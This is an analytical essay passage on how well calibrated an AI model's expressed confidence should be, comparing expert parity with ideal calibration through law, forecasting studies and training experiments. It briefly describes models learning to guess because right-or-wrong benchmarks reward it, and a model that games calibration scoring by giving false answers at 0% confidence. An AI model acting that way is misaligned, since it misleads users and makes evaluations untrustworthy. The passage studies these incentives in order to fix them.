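I think the missing step is that a misleading tone can do more harm the less the listener can check, and people usually consult specialists about things they can't check themselves. Someone who asks a neighbour for the best route to the station can look at a map, but Derek can't evaluate the evidence for his diagnosis, so he has to rely mostly on how sure Matilda sounds when he decides whether to seek a second opinion.

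### Professional care

English negligence law contains a version of the role argument. Courts normally compare a defendant with a reasonable person, but professionals present themselves as having more than ordinary skill, so courts hold them to the standard of their profession. In the classic case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors gave a patient electro-convulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant or any restraint. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor who meets the standard of a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent.

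The Bolam test would be a lenient standard for calibration wherever a whole profession is overconfident. For example, if respectable cardiologists typically sounded 90% sure when they were right 75% of the time, a model that did the same would pass.

However, English law has moved away from this test for what doctors tell their patients. In *Sidaway* (1985), a neurosurgeon had not told a patient that her operation carried a less than 1% risk of paraplegia. She developed paraplegia, and the House of Lords rejected her claim. Thirty years later, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court largely overturned that approach and required doctors to take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk can be material because it would matter to the patient, even if most doctors wouldn't mention it.

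Telling someone how likely you are to be wrong is much more like disclosing a risk than performing an operation. If *Montgomery* is the better parallel, the standard for expressed confidence should depend on what listeners need to know, even if a profession habitually falls short of it. The legal analogy then supports a stricter standard than matching the experts, at least in professions whose members tend to be overconfident.

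### A model that never claimed to be a doctor

A developer might object that its model never took on a specialist's role. The model is a general-purpose system, its terms of use may warn against relying on it for medical advice, and users who type in their symptoms anyway have made their own choice. The objection has some force because reliance alone can't create a specialist's duties, just as an astrologer doesn't become a reader's financial adviser when she invests her savings based on a newspaper horoscope.

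But someone can take on the role of an expert if he presents himself as one and people rely on him. If a man in a white coat answers questions about doses from behind a pharmacy counter, knowing that customers act on his answers, a small sign saying he isn't a pharmacist doesn't excuse him for sounding certain when he is guessing. A developer is in a similar position if its model discusses drug interactions in a doctor's vocabulary and the developer knows that users act on the answers. A developer that doesn't want this role can make the model decline such questions or answer them tentatively.

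This reply makes the role depend on the question as well as the product. The same model might need to be as careful as a pharmacist when one user asks about mixing two medicines, but not when the next asks for a limerick. Many requests fall in between, such as a novelist's question about how a poison works, and it isn't obvious which standard should apply to them.

### Forecasters and physicians

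Even if the role argument succeeds, experts can know a great deal without being well calibrated. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Lackey considers whether reliably giving true testimony is enough to make someone an expert. Her example is a very modest doctor whose doubts prevent her from believing, and therefore from knowing, her own diagnoses. If her diagnoses are nearly always right but she sounds unsure of every one, she is a seriously underconfident expert.

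Two well-known studies show how much calibration can differ between professions. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American weather forecasters were very well calibrated about rain. When they gave a 30% chance, it rained about 30% of the time. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians got 55% of the easier diagnoses right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale.

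We can't judge from four written cases how well calibrated physicians are over an ordinary week, when most patients have common complaints. The researchers chose two of the cases for their difficulty, and hand-picked hard questions tend to make people look overconfident, as the dispute over the hard-easy effect shows. Still, patients with unusual diseases most need their doctors to sound unsure, and on the harder cases the physicians' confidence barely reflected how likely they were to be wrong.

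The forecasters' advantage probably comes from their working conditions:

- They make the same kind of judgement over and over again.
- They find out within a day or so whether it rained.
- They put a number on each forecast, so anyone can score it. (The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.)

Physicians often have none of these. Their patients' problems vary, they rarely write down a probability, and they may never hear what happened to someone who recovered at home or went to another hospital.

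As a result, the expert standard is strict for rain forecasts and could be lenient for diagnoses, although a wrong diagnosis usually matters far more than a wrong forecast. Requiring models to match the best-calibrated physicians, rather than typical ones, would help, but identifying those physicians takes long records. Suppose 100 doctors are all 80% sure of every diagnosis and would all be right 80% of the time in the long run. If we test each of them on 20 cases, luck alone will make about 22 look perfectly calibrated, with exactly 16 right, and about three look overconfident by at least 20 points, with 12 or fewer right.

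Physicians' poor feedback may excuse their miscalibration, but a developer, which can test its model before release, can't use the same excuse.

### Predicting experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with a group of specialists, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, on 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. All the experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen the results in training. One question asked whether giving a laser trap more power would change the temperature of a beam of atoms or the number of atoms in it.

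The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and the specialists about 20%. Both groups also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in each answer and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The specialists' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated outcomes more feasible to predict, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their ratings.

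The table shows the specialists' results before they received any background information. The 49 in the last row is 405 minus the sum of the other four rows.

| Rating | Questions at this level of predictability | Share right | Questions at this level of confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 65 | 3.1% | 50 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 135 | 5.9% | 96 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 49 | 12.2% | 92 | 17.4% |
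| 4 | 107 | 27.1% | 147 | 28.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 49 | 75.5% | 20 | 30.0% |

The 80% figure comes from 49 questions. The specialists answered 37 (75.5%) correctly at first and 39 (79.6%) after reading some background. The sample is small, but the gap between 75.5% and 27.1% is too large for chance alone to explain.

The results for confidence are much worse. The specialists were right on only 30% of the 20 questions where they gave their answers the highest confidence rating. The counts in the table give an AUROC, a measure of resolution on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, of about 0.83 for predictability and 0.62 for confidence. These specialists were very good at spotting which questions science could already answer, but only modestly good at telling which of their own answers were right. Sehwag and colleagues call the specialists strongly calibrated, but they measured something closer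 to resolution, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

The models also differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro gave its top confidence rating to 171 questions and got 26% of them right, barely more than the 25% it got right at the rating below. But GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at a confidence rating of 2 to 24% at a rating of 4, about the same increase as the specialists', whose accuracy rose from 12.5% to 28.6%. The models lacked the specialists' ability to pick out the predictable questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave the top predictability rating to about 125 questions and got only 25% of them right.

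Some of the specialists' lead may come from being able to look things up. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search for the models because a model might otherwise have found the paper containing the answer. But the specialist whose sample response they publish cited specific figures from earlier papers, one of which reported nearly the same measurement. That specialist rated the outcome "very feasible" to predict but was only "somewhat confident" in the answer, which was right. If many of the 49 questions were like this, part of the specialists' advantage was knowing where to look. A fairer test would let both sides search the literature published before each experiment.

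The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all date from late 2025. The results are good evidence that those models fell short of specialists in one important respect, but they don't show whether today's models still do.

### Professional forecasters against bots

More recent evidence comes from forecasting, where people and machines both have to state probabilities. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which developers' bots compete with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals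 still beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) supports the same conclusion. ForecastBench is a separate test that compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

These results measure overall forecasting skill, of which calibration is only one part. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses rewards calibration and resolution together. Take the Brier scores of two forecasters who answer yes-or-no questions on which half the outcomes are "yes", so that both start from 0.25:

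$$\text{First forecaster: } 0.25 + 0 - 0.10 = 0.15$$

$$\text{Second forecaster: } 0.25 + 0.03 - 0.13 = 0.15$$

They tie, but the first is perfectly calibrated, while the second's probabilities are typically off by about 17 percentage points (the square root of 0.03). The second makes up for this with better resolution. Either side in the Metaculus tie could likewise be better calibrated than the other. To compare calibration alone, Metaculus would have to report how often events happened when each side gave them a 70% chance, an 80% chance and so on.

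The bots may also have help that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't get. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes two separate tests: a leaderboard that gives major models a fixed prompt, and tournaments in which developers enter their own bots. A developer could average several of a model's forecasts, or correct them for known overconfidence, before the bot submits a number. A bot can therefore be well calibrated even if its underlying model isn't, and the same model might sound far too sure in conversation, where nobody has corrected its tone.

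The professionals are experts in forecasting rather than in the subjects they forecast. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives typical questions from the spring round, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. A bot that ties with the professionals has matched some of the best human forecasters, but it hasn't necessarily matched a car analyst on cars. SciPredict still doesn't show that models in general can't match experts, because the tournaments used newer models and let developers build systems around them.

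### Questions that cross fields

Many questions need expertise from more than one profession. Suppose someone who had a seizure last month asks a model whether they can drive a hire car across France next week. A neurologist could say whether driving is medically safe, a lawyer whether the person's licence is still valid, and an insurance broker whether the policy would cover them. The answer to the whole question is yes only if the answer to each part is yes.

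Now suppose the model is 90% sure of a "yes" on each part and is as well calibrated as the relevant specialist. If the three parts are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

If a conclusion requires three judgments to be right, and each has a 90% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 73% chance when the judgments are independent. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. A model that sounds 90% sure of each judgment and equally sure of the conclusion may therefore be overconfident about the conclusion by 17 points, even though it met the expert standard on each judgment. Users will act on the conclusion, and no specialist has a record of getting such conclusions right. Family doctors and legal advisers combine advice from several fields, but they seldom find out how often the combined advice was correct.

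The expert standard can still apply to the parts, but for the conclusion, the model has to work out how their uncertainties combine. We can judge how well it does this by checking how often such conclusions turn out to be true, which is effectively the standard of ideal calibration.

### Questions without experts

Some questions have no recognised experts. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether people will still learn to drive in 2080, or whether two particular sisters will stay friends if they open a bakery together.

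For questions that will have a clear answer fairly soon, good general forecasters could stand in for the missing specialists. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This suggests that a crowd can be well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But a crowd's average is a demanding standard for a single speaker. It also can't be used for the bakery, which nobody is forecasting, and is little use for 2080, because most of today's forecasters won't live to learn the result.

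On such questions a model can still warn users that the answer is hard to predict, as the scientists in SciPredict did. They gave the two lowest predictability ratings to 200 of the 405 questions and got only ten of those right, so their warnings were well founded. A model could likewise tell the user that nobody has a record of answering this kind of question correctly. If the user still asks for the model's best guess, the expert standard doesn't determine how sure it should sound, because there is no expert to match.

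## Perfect calibration as the standard

Even where there is no expert to match, there is a fact about how often a speaker is right. Ideal calibration takes that fact as the standard, however well or badly anyone else does. The argument for it is short:

1. Listeners use a speaker's expressed confidence to estimate the chance that a claim is true.
2. If that confidence differs at all from how often the speaker is right, a listener who takes it at face value gets the chance wrong.
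3. So miscalibration of any size misinforms, and a speaker ought to have none.

This argument doesn't depend on how well calibrated people are, though human performance may still excuse poor calibration in a model. An excuse, unlike a justification, admits that an act was wrong and denies only that the person deserves much blame. Suppose every greengrocer in a town has scales that read 20 grams too heavy. A greengrocer who could buy no others has a decent excuse, but his customers still get less fruit than they pay for, and he loses the excuse once accurate scales go on sale. Likewise, people's frequent errors when they feel certain may show that good calibration is hard, but they don't give anyone a reason to want a model that is wrong as often when it sounds certain.

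### What a small error costs

The argument treats a gap of two points as a fault just like a gap of 20, but the larger gap does much more harm. Suppose a claim has a chance $p$ of being true and the speaker sounds $p + d$ sure. Each listener acts on the claim only if its chance of being true is above some threshold $t$, which depends on what they stand to gain or lose. If a listener gains $1-t$ by acting on a true claim and loses $t$ by acting on a false one, acting is worth $p - t$ on average.

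The exaggeration makes no difference to listeners whose thresholds are below $p$ or above $p + d$. Those in between act when they shouldn't, and each loses $t - p$. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is

$$\int_{p}^{p+d} (t-p)\,dt = \frac{d^2}{2}$$

Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the harm, so a model that is 20 points off does 100 times as much harm as one that is two points off. The third step of the argument still holds, because even a tiny gap misleads someone. But a developer who has cut the gap from 20 points to two has already removed 99% of the harm, and other work may be more useful than removing the rest.

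### Cheap ways to be calibrated

A more serious problem is that a speaker can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes three increasingly strict requirements for a weather forecaster. The weakest requires the average forecast to match the share of days with rain. A stricter one requires the two to match also on days when the forecast is above some chosen level. The strictest, taken from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, requires a match at every level of forecast, as in the classic definition of calibration. A forecaster who gives the city's average chance of rain every morning, as Ben would in the example of the three speakers, meets all three.

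A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving only false answers, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and saying it is 0% sure of each one. Its confidence would match its accuracy, because none of its answers would be true. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that training a model for calibration alone could teach it to do this.

Defenders of perfect calibration can accept both examples and add requirements for accuracy and resolution. But then "perfect calibration" is a misleading name for their standard, and we would learn very little from a developer's announcement that it had achieved perfect calibration.

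### Calibrated overall, wrong for some

Suppose a model sounds 80% sure of everything. It answers 800 questions in English and gets 90% right, then answers 200 in Yoruba and gets 40% right. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 questions. Yet it is 40 points overconfident with Yoruba speakers and 10 points underconfident with English speakers.

The obvious remedy is to require calibration within each group. In 2018 the computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed a demanding version, which they named multicalibration. The tester defines many groups, which may overlap. In each group, the model's accuracy must match its confidence, within a small margin, at every level of confidence. If a nurse asks about a drug interaction in Yoruba, the question counts towards the results for medicine, for Yoruba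 and for nurses.

This also makes Ben's trick harder. To be calibrated in both languages, the model in the example has to sound 90% sure in English and 40% sure in Yoruba, so its tone starts to indicate how reliable an answer is. Its resolution rises from zero to $0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.04$.

The standard of perfect calibration depends on how finely the tester groups the questions. If every question were its own group, a calibrated model would have to express 100% confidence in each right answer and 0% in each wrong one, which amounts to knowing everything. Damani and colleagues point out that an answer is either right or wrong once the model has given it, and that a probability in between makes sense only for someone with limited information or computing power. The standard therefore has to specify the groups, and the idea of calibration alone doesn't determine them. Languages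 and subjects seem like sensible groups to start with, because accuracy often differs between them and users can't easily tell when it does.

### What a test can confirm

No finite test can show that a model is exactly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated speaker gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, there is about a 13% chance that exactly 90 are right, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 2.4 percentage points. A developer that required a measured gap of zero would therefore reject most perfectly calibrated speakers.

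Grading more answers improves the estimate of a model's accuracy, but slowly. With 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, the measured accuracy will usually be within two percentage points of the true figure. Getting within half a point takes nearly 14,000. Testing multicalibration takes many more, because each combination of subject, language and confidence level needs its own sample. Ten subjects, ten languages and five confidence levels make 500 combinations, so 1,000 answers for each means grading half a million.

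The difficulty of confirming perfect calibration is a weak argument for human parity, which is even harder to confirm. Testing for parity requires estimating the calibration of both the model and a sample of people, and chance affects both estimates. Any numerical standard needs a margin for error. A test can still show that a model is clearly miscalibrated, or that any remaining gap is probably smaller than, say, two points.

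### Does "ought implies can" defeat the ideal?

Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. They usually credit this principle to Kant. If no speaker can be perfectly calibrated on every subject and with every group of users, it seems to follow that no speaker has a duty to be.

Perfect calibration can't be the minimum standard, because a minimum that every possible model fails can't separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. But it can still be the target. A piano tuner aims for exactly the right pitch, rather than the pitch of the average neglected piano, even though she never quite gets there. She needs the exact pitch to know which way to turn the pin, and she can fully meet a duty to get as close to it as she reasonably can.

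Inability excuses poor calibration less in a language model than in a person, because the duty falls on the developer, which can test and retrain the model before it talks to anyone. A person in conversation has no such opportunity. The excuse is weaker still if models are overconfident largely because of how developers train and test them.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, pushes the model towards a kind of calibration. They show that a model which consistently gives too much or too little probability to a whole class of texts could lower its training loss by rescaling those probabilities. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning,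 the later stage in which developers reward good answers.

Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors are a side effect of the calibration that comes from pretraining, which concerns how often a model produces various texts. Ideal calibration doesn't require a model to make things up, because it concerns how sure the model's statements sound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never make anything up if it had a fixed list of answers and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. If it also sounded certain of the answers it gave, it would meet the ideal.

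The problem arises later, when developers judge models by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy on these tests.

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 70 questions out of 100. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30, while the other guesses and gets six of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and nothing else counts, the model that guesses scores 76 and the other scores 70, even though the first gave 24 wrong answers and the second gave none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide suggested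 that an admission of ignorance might score below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

This shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of any model's overconfidence the incentive explains. Measuring that requires an experiment with different rewards.

### Answering only above a threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change the scoring of the main tests, since adding a few separate tests for made-up answers leaves the incentive in place. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, answering is better than admitting ignorance when

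$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. So a model gets the highest average score by following the instructions. The table shows the average score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Target $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
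| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the cost at 0.75 as 2, but this must be a slip. Their formula gives 3, and a cost of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

With a target of 0.75, the guesser from the earlier example drops from 76 points to $76 - 24 \times 3 = 4$, while the more candid one stays at 70. Some school exams have used the same idea. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, so a blind guess earned zero points on average.

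If a test penalises mistakes without saying by how much, how well a cautious or a bold model scores depends on a number that neither could know. When the test states its confidence target, the same model can be the best at every target, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers can check this without asking the model for a percentage. If a model answers a question when the target is 0.75 but declines when it is 0.9, its confidence must be between the two, so testers can check whether between 75% and 90% of such answers are right.

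The scheme has only three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". It doesn't score hedging, and ordinary users don't state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow the instruction in tests and still sound sure of everything in conversation.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues built the incentive into training. The usual reward for a reasoning model is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer and subtracted the Brier penalty:

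$$\text{reward} = y - (q-y)^2$$

As before, $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer whose chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The model does best by setting $q$ equal to $p$. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, whereas naming Lyon with 0% confidence earns nothing.

Some penalties for poor calibration can reward deliberately false answers. With the logarithmic rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while an answer the model knows is false would score 0 if the model gave it 0% confidence.

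Training on this Brier reward is like giving the model every possible confidence target at once. Multiplying the points in Kalai and colleagues' scheme by $1-t$, where $t$ is the target, means that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. A model with confidence $q$ answers whenever the target is below $q$. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer therefore earns $q - q^2/2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2/2$, which are half the values in Damani's reward.

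Damani and colleagues tried this training method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another version on mathematics problems, and tested both on other sets of questions too.

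| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, usual reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, Brier reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, Brier reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward improved calibration and resolution with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 points to 3. The results on unfamiliar datasets are for the version trained on HotpotQA.

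The model trained with the usual right-or-wrong reward seems to have been about as overconfident as it could be. It got 37% of HotpotQA wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it said "100%" every time. Training lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, closer to a level of confidence that was already too high. On the unfamiliar sets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. This is better evidence that right-or-wrong rewards damage calibration than an argument from incentives, though it comes from one small model.

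Telling the conventionally trained model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than training with the Brier reward. When Damani and colleagues tried that instruction, the model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward still reached 0.09 when they told it to skip that step, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

On unfamiliar questions the model was still off by 21 points, seven times the gap on HotpotQA. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. A developer that reported only the HotpotQA figure would make the model look much better calibrated than it is on unfamiliar questions, which is a practical reason to ask for results by subject. Because the model stated its confidence as a number, the experiment doesn't show that it would convey the right level of confidence in words.

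### Rewarding faithful words

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for faithful expression, the match between a model's words and its own confidence. In training, the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence. The researchers estimate its internal confidence from repeated answers and give a higher reward when the scores agree with that estimate, with smaller rewards for accuracy and for calibration against the facts. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are, and the training gives extra weight to faithful answers for which this prediction was accurate. This is the "metacognitive feedback" of the title. Afterwards, a second model rewrites the answer, turning the scores into hedges.

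On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Accuracy also rose. With rewards but no metacognitive feedback, Llama reached 0.77 and Qwen only 0.51. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them.

Almost all of the gain remained when the confidence scores became words. Llama's score slipped to 0.82 and Qwen's stayed at 0.83. This matters for any standard that applies to ordinary sentences. A developer could try adding the same rewriting stage to a model trained with the Brier reward, so that the hedges would be based on a number that matched the facts.

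Faithfulness alone doesn't make a model perfectly calibrated, because the model's internal confidence may be wrong. Liu and colleagues consider the trade-off between faithfulness and calibration inherent, and say that which to prioritize depends on the application. In their results, the trade-off appeared in Llama but not in Qwen. Llama trained without metacognitive feedback was less faithful, but its internal confidence predicted correctness better, with a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.26 with the feedback. For Qwen, metacognitive feedback improved both.

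Both sets of experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The results still weaken the argument that models can't be perfectly calibrated, because modest changes to the reward improved calibration a lot. But the 21-point gap on unfamiliar questions suggests that developers don't yet know how to achieve perfect calibration on every kind of question, which is a good reason to treat it as a target and set a lower minimum.

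### When to hedge

Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives its answer an 80% chance of being right has to decide whether to state the answer flatly, hedge it or decline to answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from errors such as a wrong dose of medicine. The October 2025 version ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also advised models to hedge more when a mistake would do more harm.

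OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October it reorganised the whole text around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes truthfulness about what a model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

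The 2025 ranking is sensible, but it doesn't tell an 80%-sure model what to do. For that we need to know how much better each outcome is than the next. As an illustration, give a confident right answer 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer $-c$. Then a flat answer is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average and a hedged one $0.7p - (1-p)$. The flat answer is better when $0.3p > (c-1)(1-p)$, which gives

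$$p > \frac{c-1}{c-0.7}$$

If $c$ is 2, the model should answer without hedging when its confidence is above 77%, and if $c$ is 3, when it is above 87%. A hedged answer is better than no answer when $0.7p > 1-p$, which means confidence above 59%. The table adds two variations, and all four rows follow OpenAI's order.

| Points | Decline below | Hedge between | Speak flatly above |
|---|---|---|---|
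| Confident wrong answer −2 | 59% | 59% and 77% | 77% |
| Confident wrong answer −3 | 59% | 59% and 87% | 87% |
| Hedged wrong answer −2, confident wrong answer −4 | 74% | 74% and 87% | 87% |
| Confident wrong answer −2, hedged right answer 0.9 | 53% | 53% and 91% | 91% |

At 80% confidence, the model should answer without hedging in the first row and hedge in the other three, even though its estimate of its own accuracy is perfect in every case. The rows differ in how bad a mistake is and how much a hedge takes away from a right answer, and the model can't determine either one from even perfect calibration.

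This conflicts with the ideal. Suppose listeners take a flat answer to mean the speaker is about 95% sure. A model that is 80% sure which year a film came out, and states the year flatly, follows the first row of the table but sounds 15 percentage points too sure. When stakes are high, a model can instead sound less sure than it is. If someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, a model that is 99% sure it isn't would do harm by sounding 70% sure, however dangerous the subject. The scoring also favors a flat answer here, since even with a penalty of 10 for a confident wrong answer, the model should speak flatly when it is more than 97% sure.

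The model and the user may also both adjust for the stakes. A patient who asks about a dose already knows that a mistake could be serious, and will probably want more certainty before acting. If the model also understates its confidence because the question is medical, the patient is being cautious about a claim that was already understated, and may ignore good advice.

A model should say more about its uncertainty when the stakes are higher, but how sure it sounds should depend on the facts. If someone asks when a film came out, "I think it was 1994" is enough. If a patient asks about a dose and the model is equally sure, it should say that it puts the chance at about four in five, explain what it is unsure of and tell the patient to check with a pharmacist before taking anything.

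## How users read confidence, and what that implies for the standard

All three standards apply to the confidence a model expresses, but users may interpret it differently. A model that tells a patient the chance is about four in five has informed the patient only if the patient then believes roughly that. The best argument for human parity starts from how users make these interpretations.

### Why confidence persuades

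In Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well calibrated one. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

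Trusting confident speakers makes sense if speakers are usually surer when they are right, but people can quickly lose trust in someone who turns out to be confidently wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked participants to judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to the magazine The Psychologist, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but they favored the unconfident one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that people presume confidence is a good sign of accuracy until they learn how the two are related in a particular speaker, and then go by that speaker's calibration.

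Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, showed how much the effect of an adviser's confidence on credibility depends on feedback. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% sure of each estimate. In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs, and later rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

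| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% sure | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% sure | 3.67 | 2.84 |

With feedback, then, confidence helped the accurate adviser and hurt the inaccurate one. In a second study, some participants got no feedback. On average they moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards the confident adviser's and 60% of the way towards the unsure adviser's, regardless of how good the advice was. Others could buy feedback with lottery tickets for a cash prize. Confidence made them less likely to buy feedback that could have exposed bad advice. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought some, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

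### What keeps confident people in check

A colleague who is often wrong becomes known for it, even to people who have never asked her anything, and this limits the damage her mistakes do. Chatbots have reputations too, but a good general reputation is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable on Portuguese inheritance law, and an update can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight.

Many people use the same assistant every day, which can help them learn how far to trust its confidence, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Most of the hesitation they would notice in a person disappears in text. A person who loses credibility has a reason to be more careful next time, but a chatbot that loses a user's trust keeps the same tone unless the developer finds out and retrains it.

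Even among people, the penalty for overconfidence depends on whether they express it in words or only in their manner. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* by Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2018), participants assessed potential collaborators and advisers, then learned how well these people had performed. They turned against those who had put their overconfidence into words. But they still preferred people who had shown overconfidence only in their manner to cautious people, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out false. The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability, because someone who only looked sure can deny having claimed to be.

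Fluent prose, a tidy layout and a long explanation all suggest that a chatbot is competent, even when its answer contains no claim of certainty. If users respond to these features as they do to a person's confident manner, they may notice that a date was wrong and still trust answers written in the style that made them believe it.

### The discounting argument

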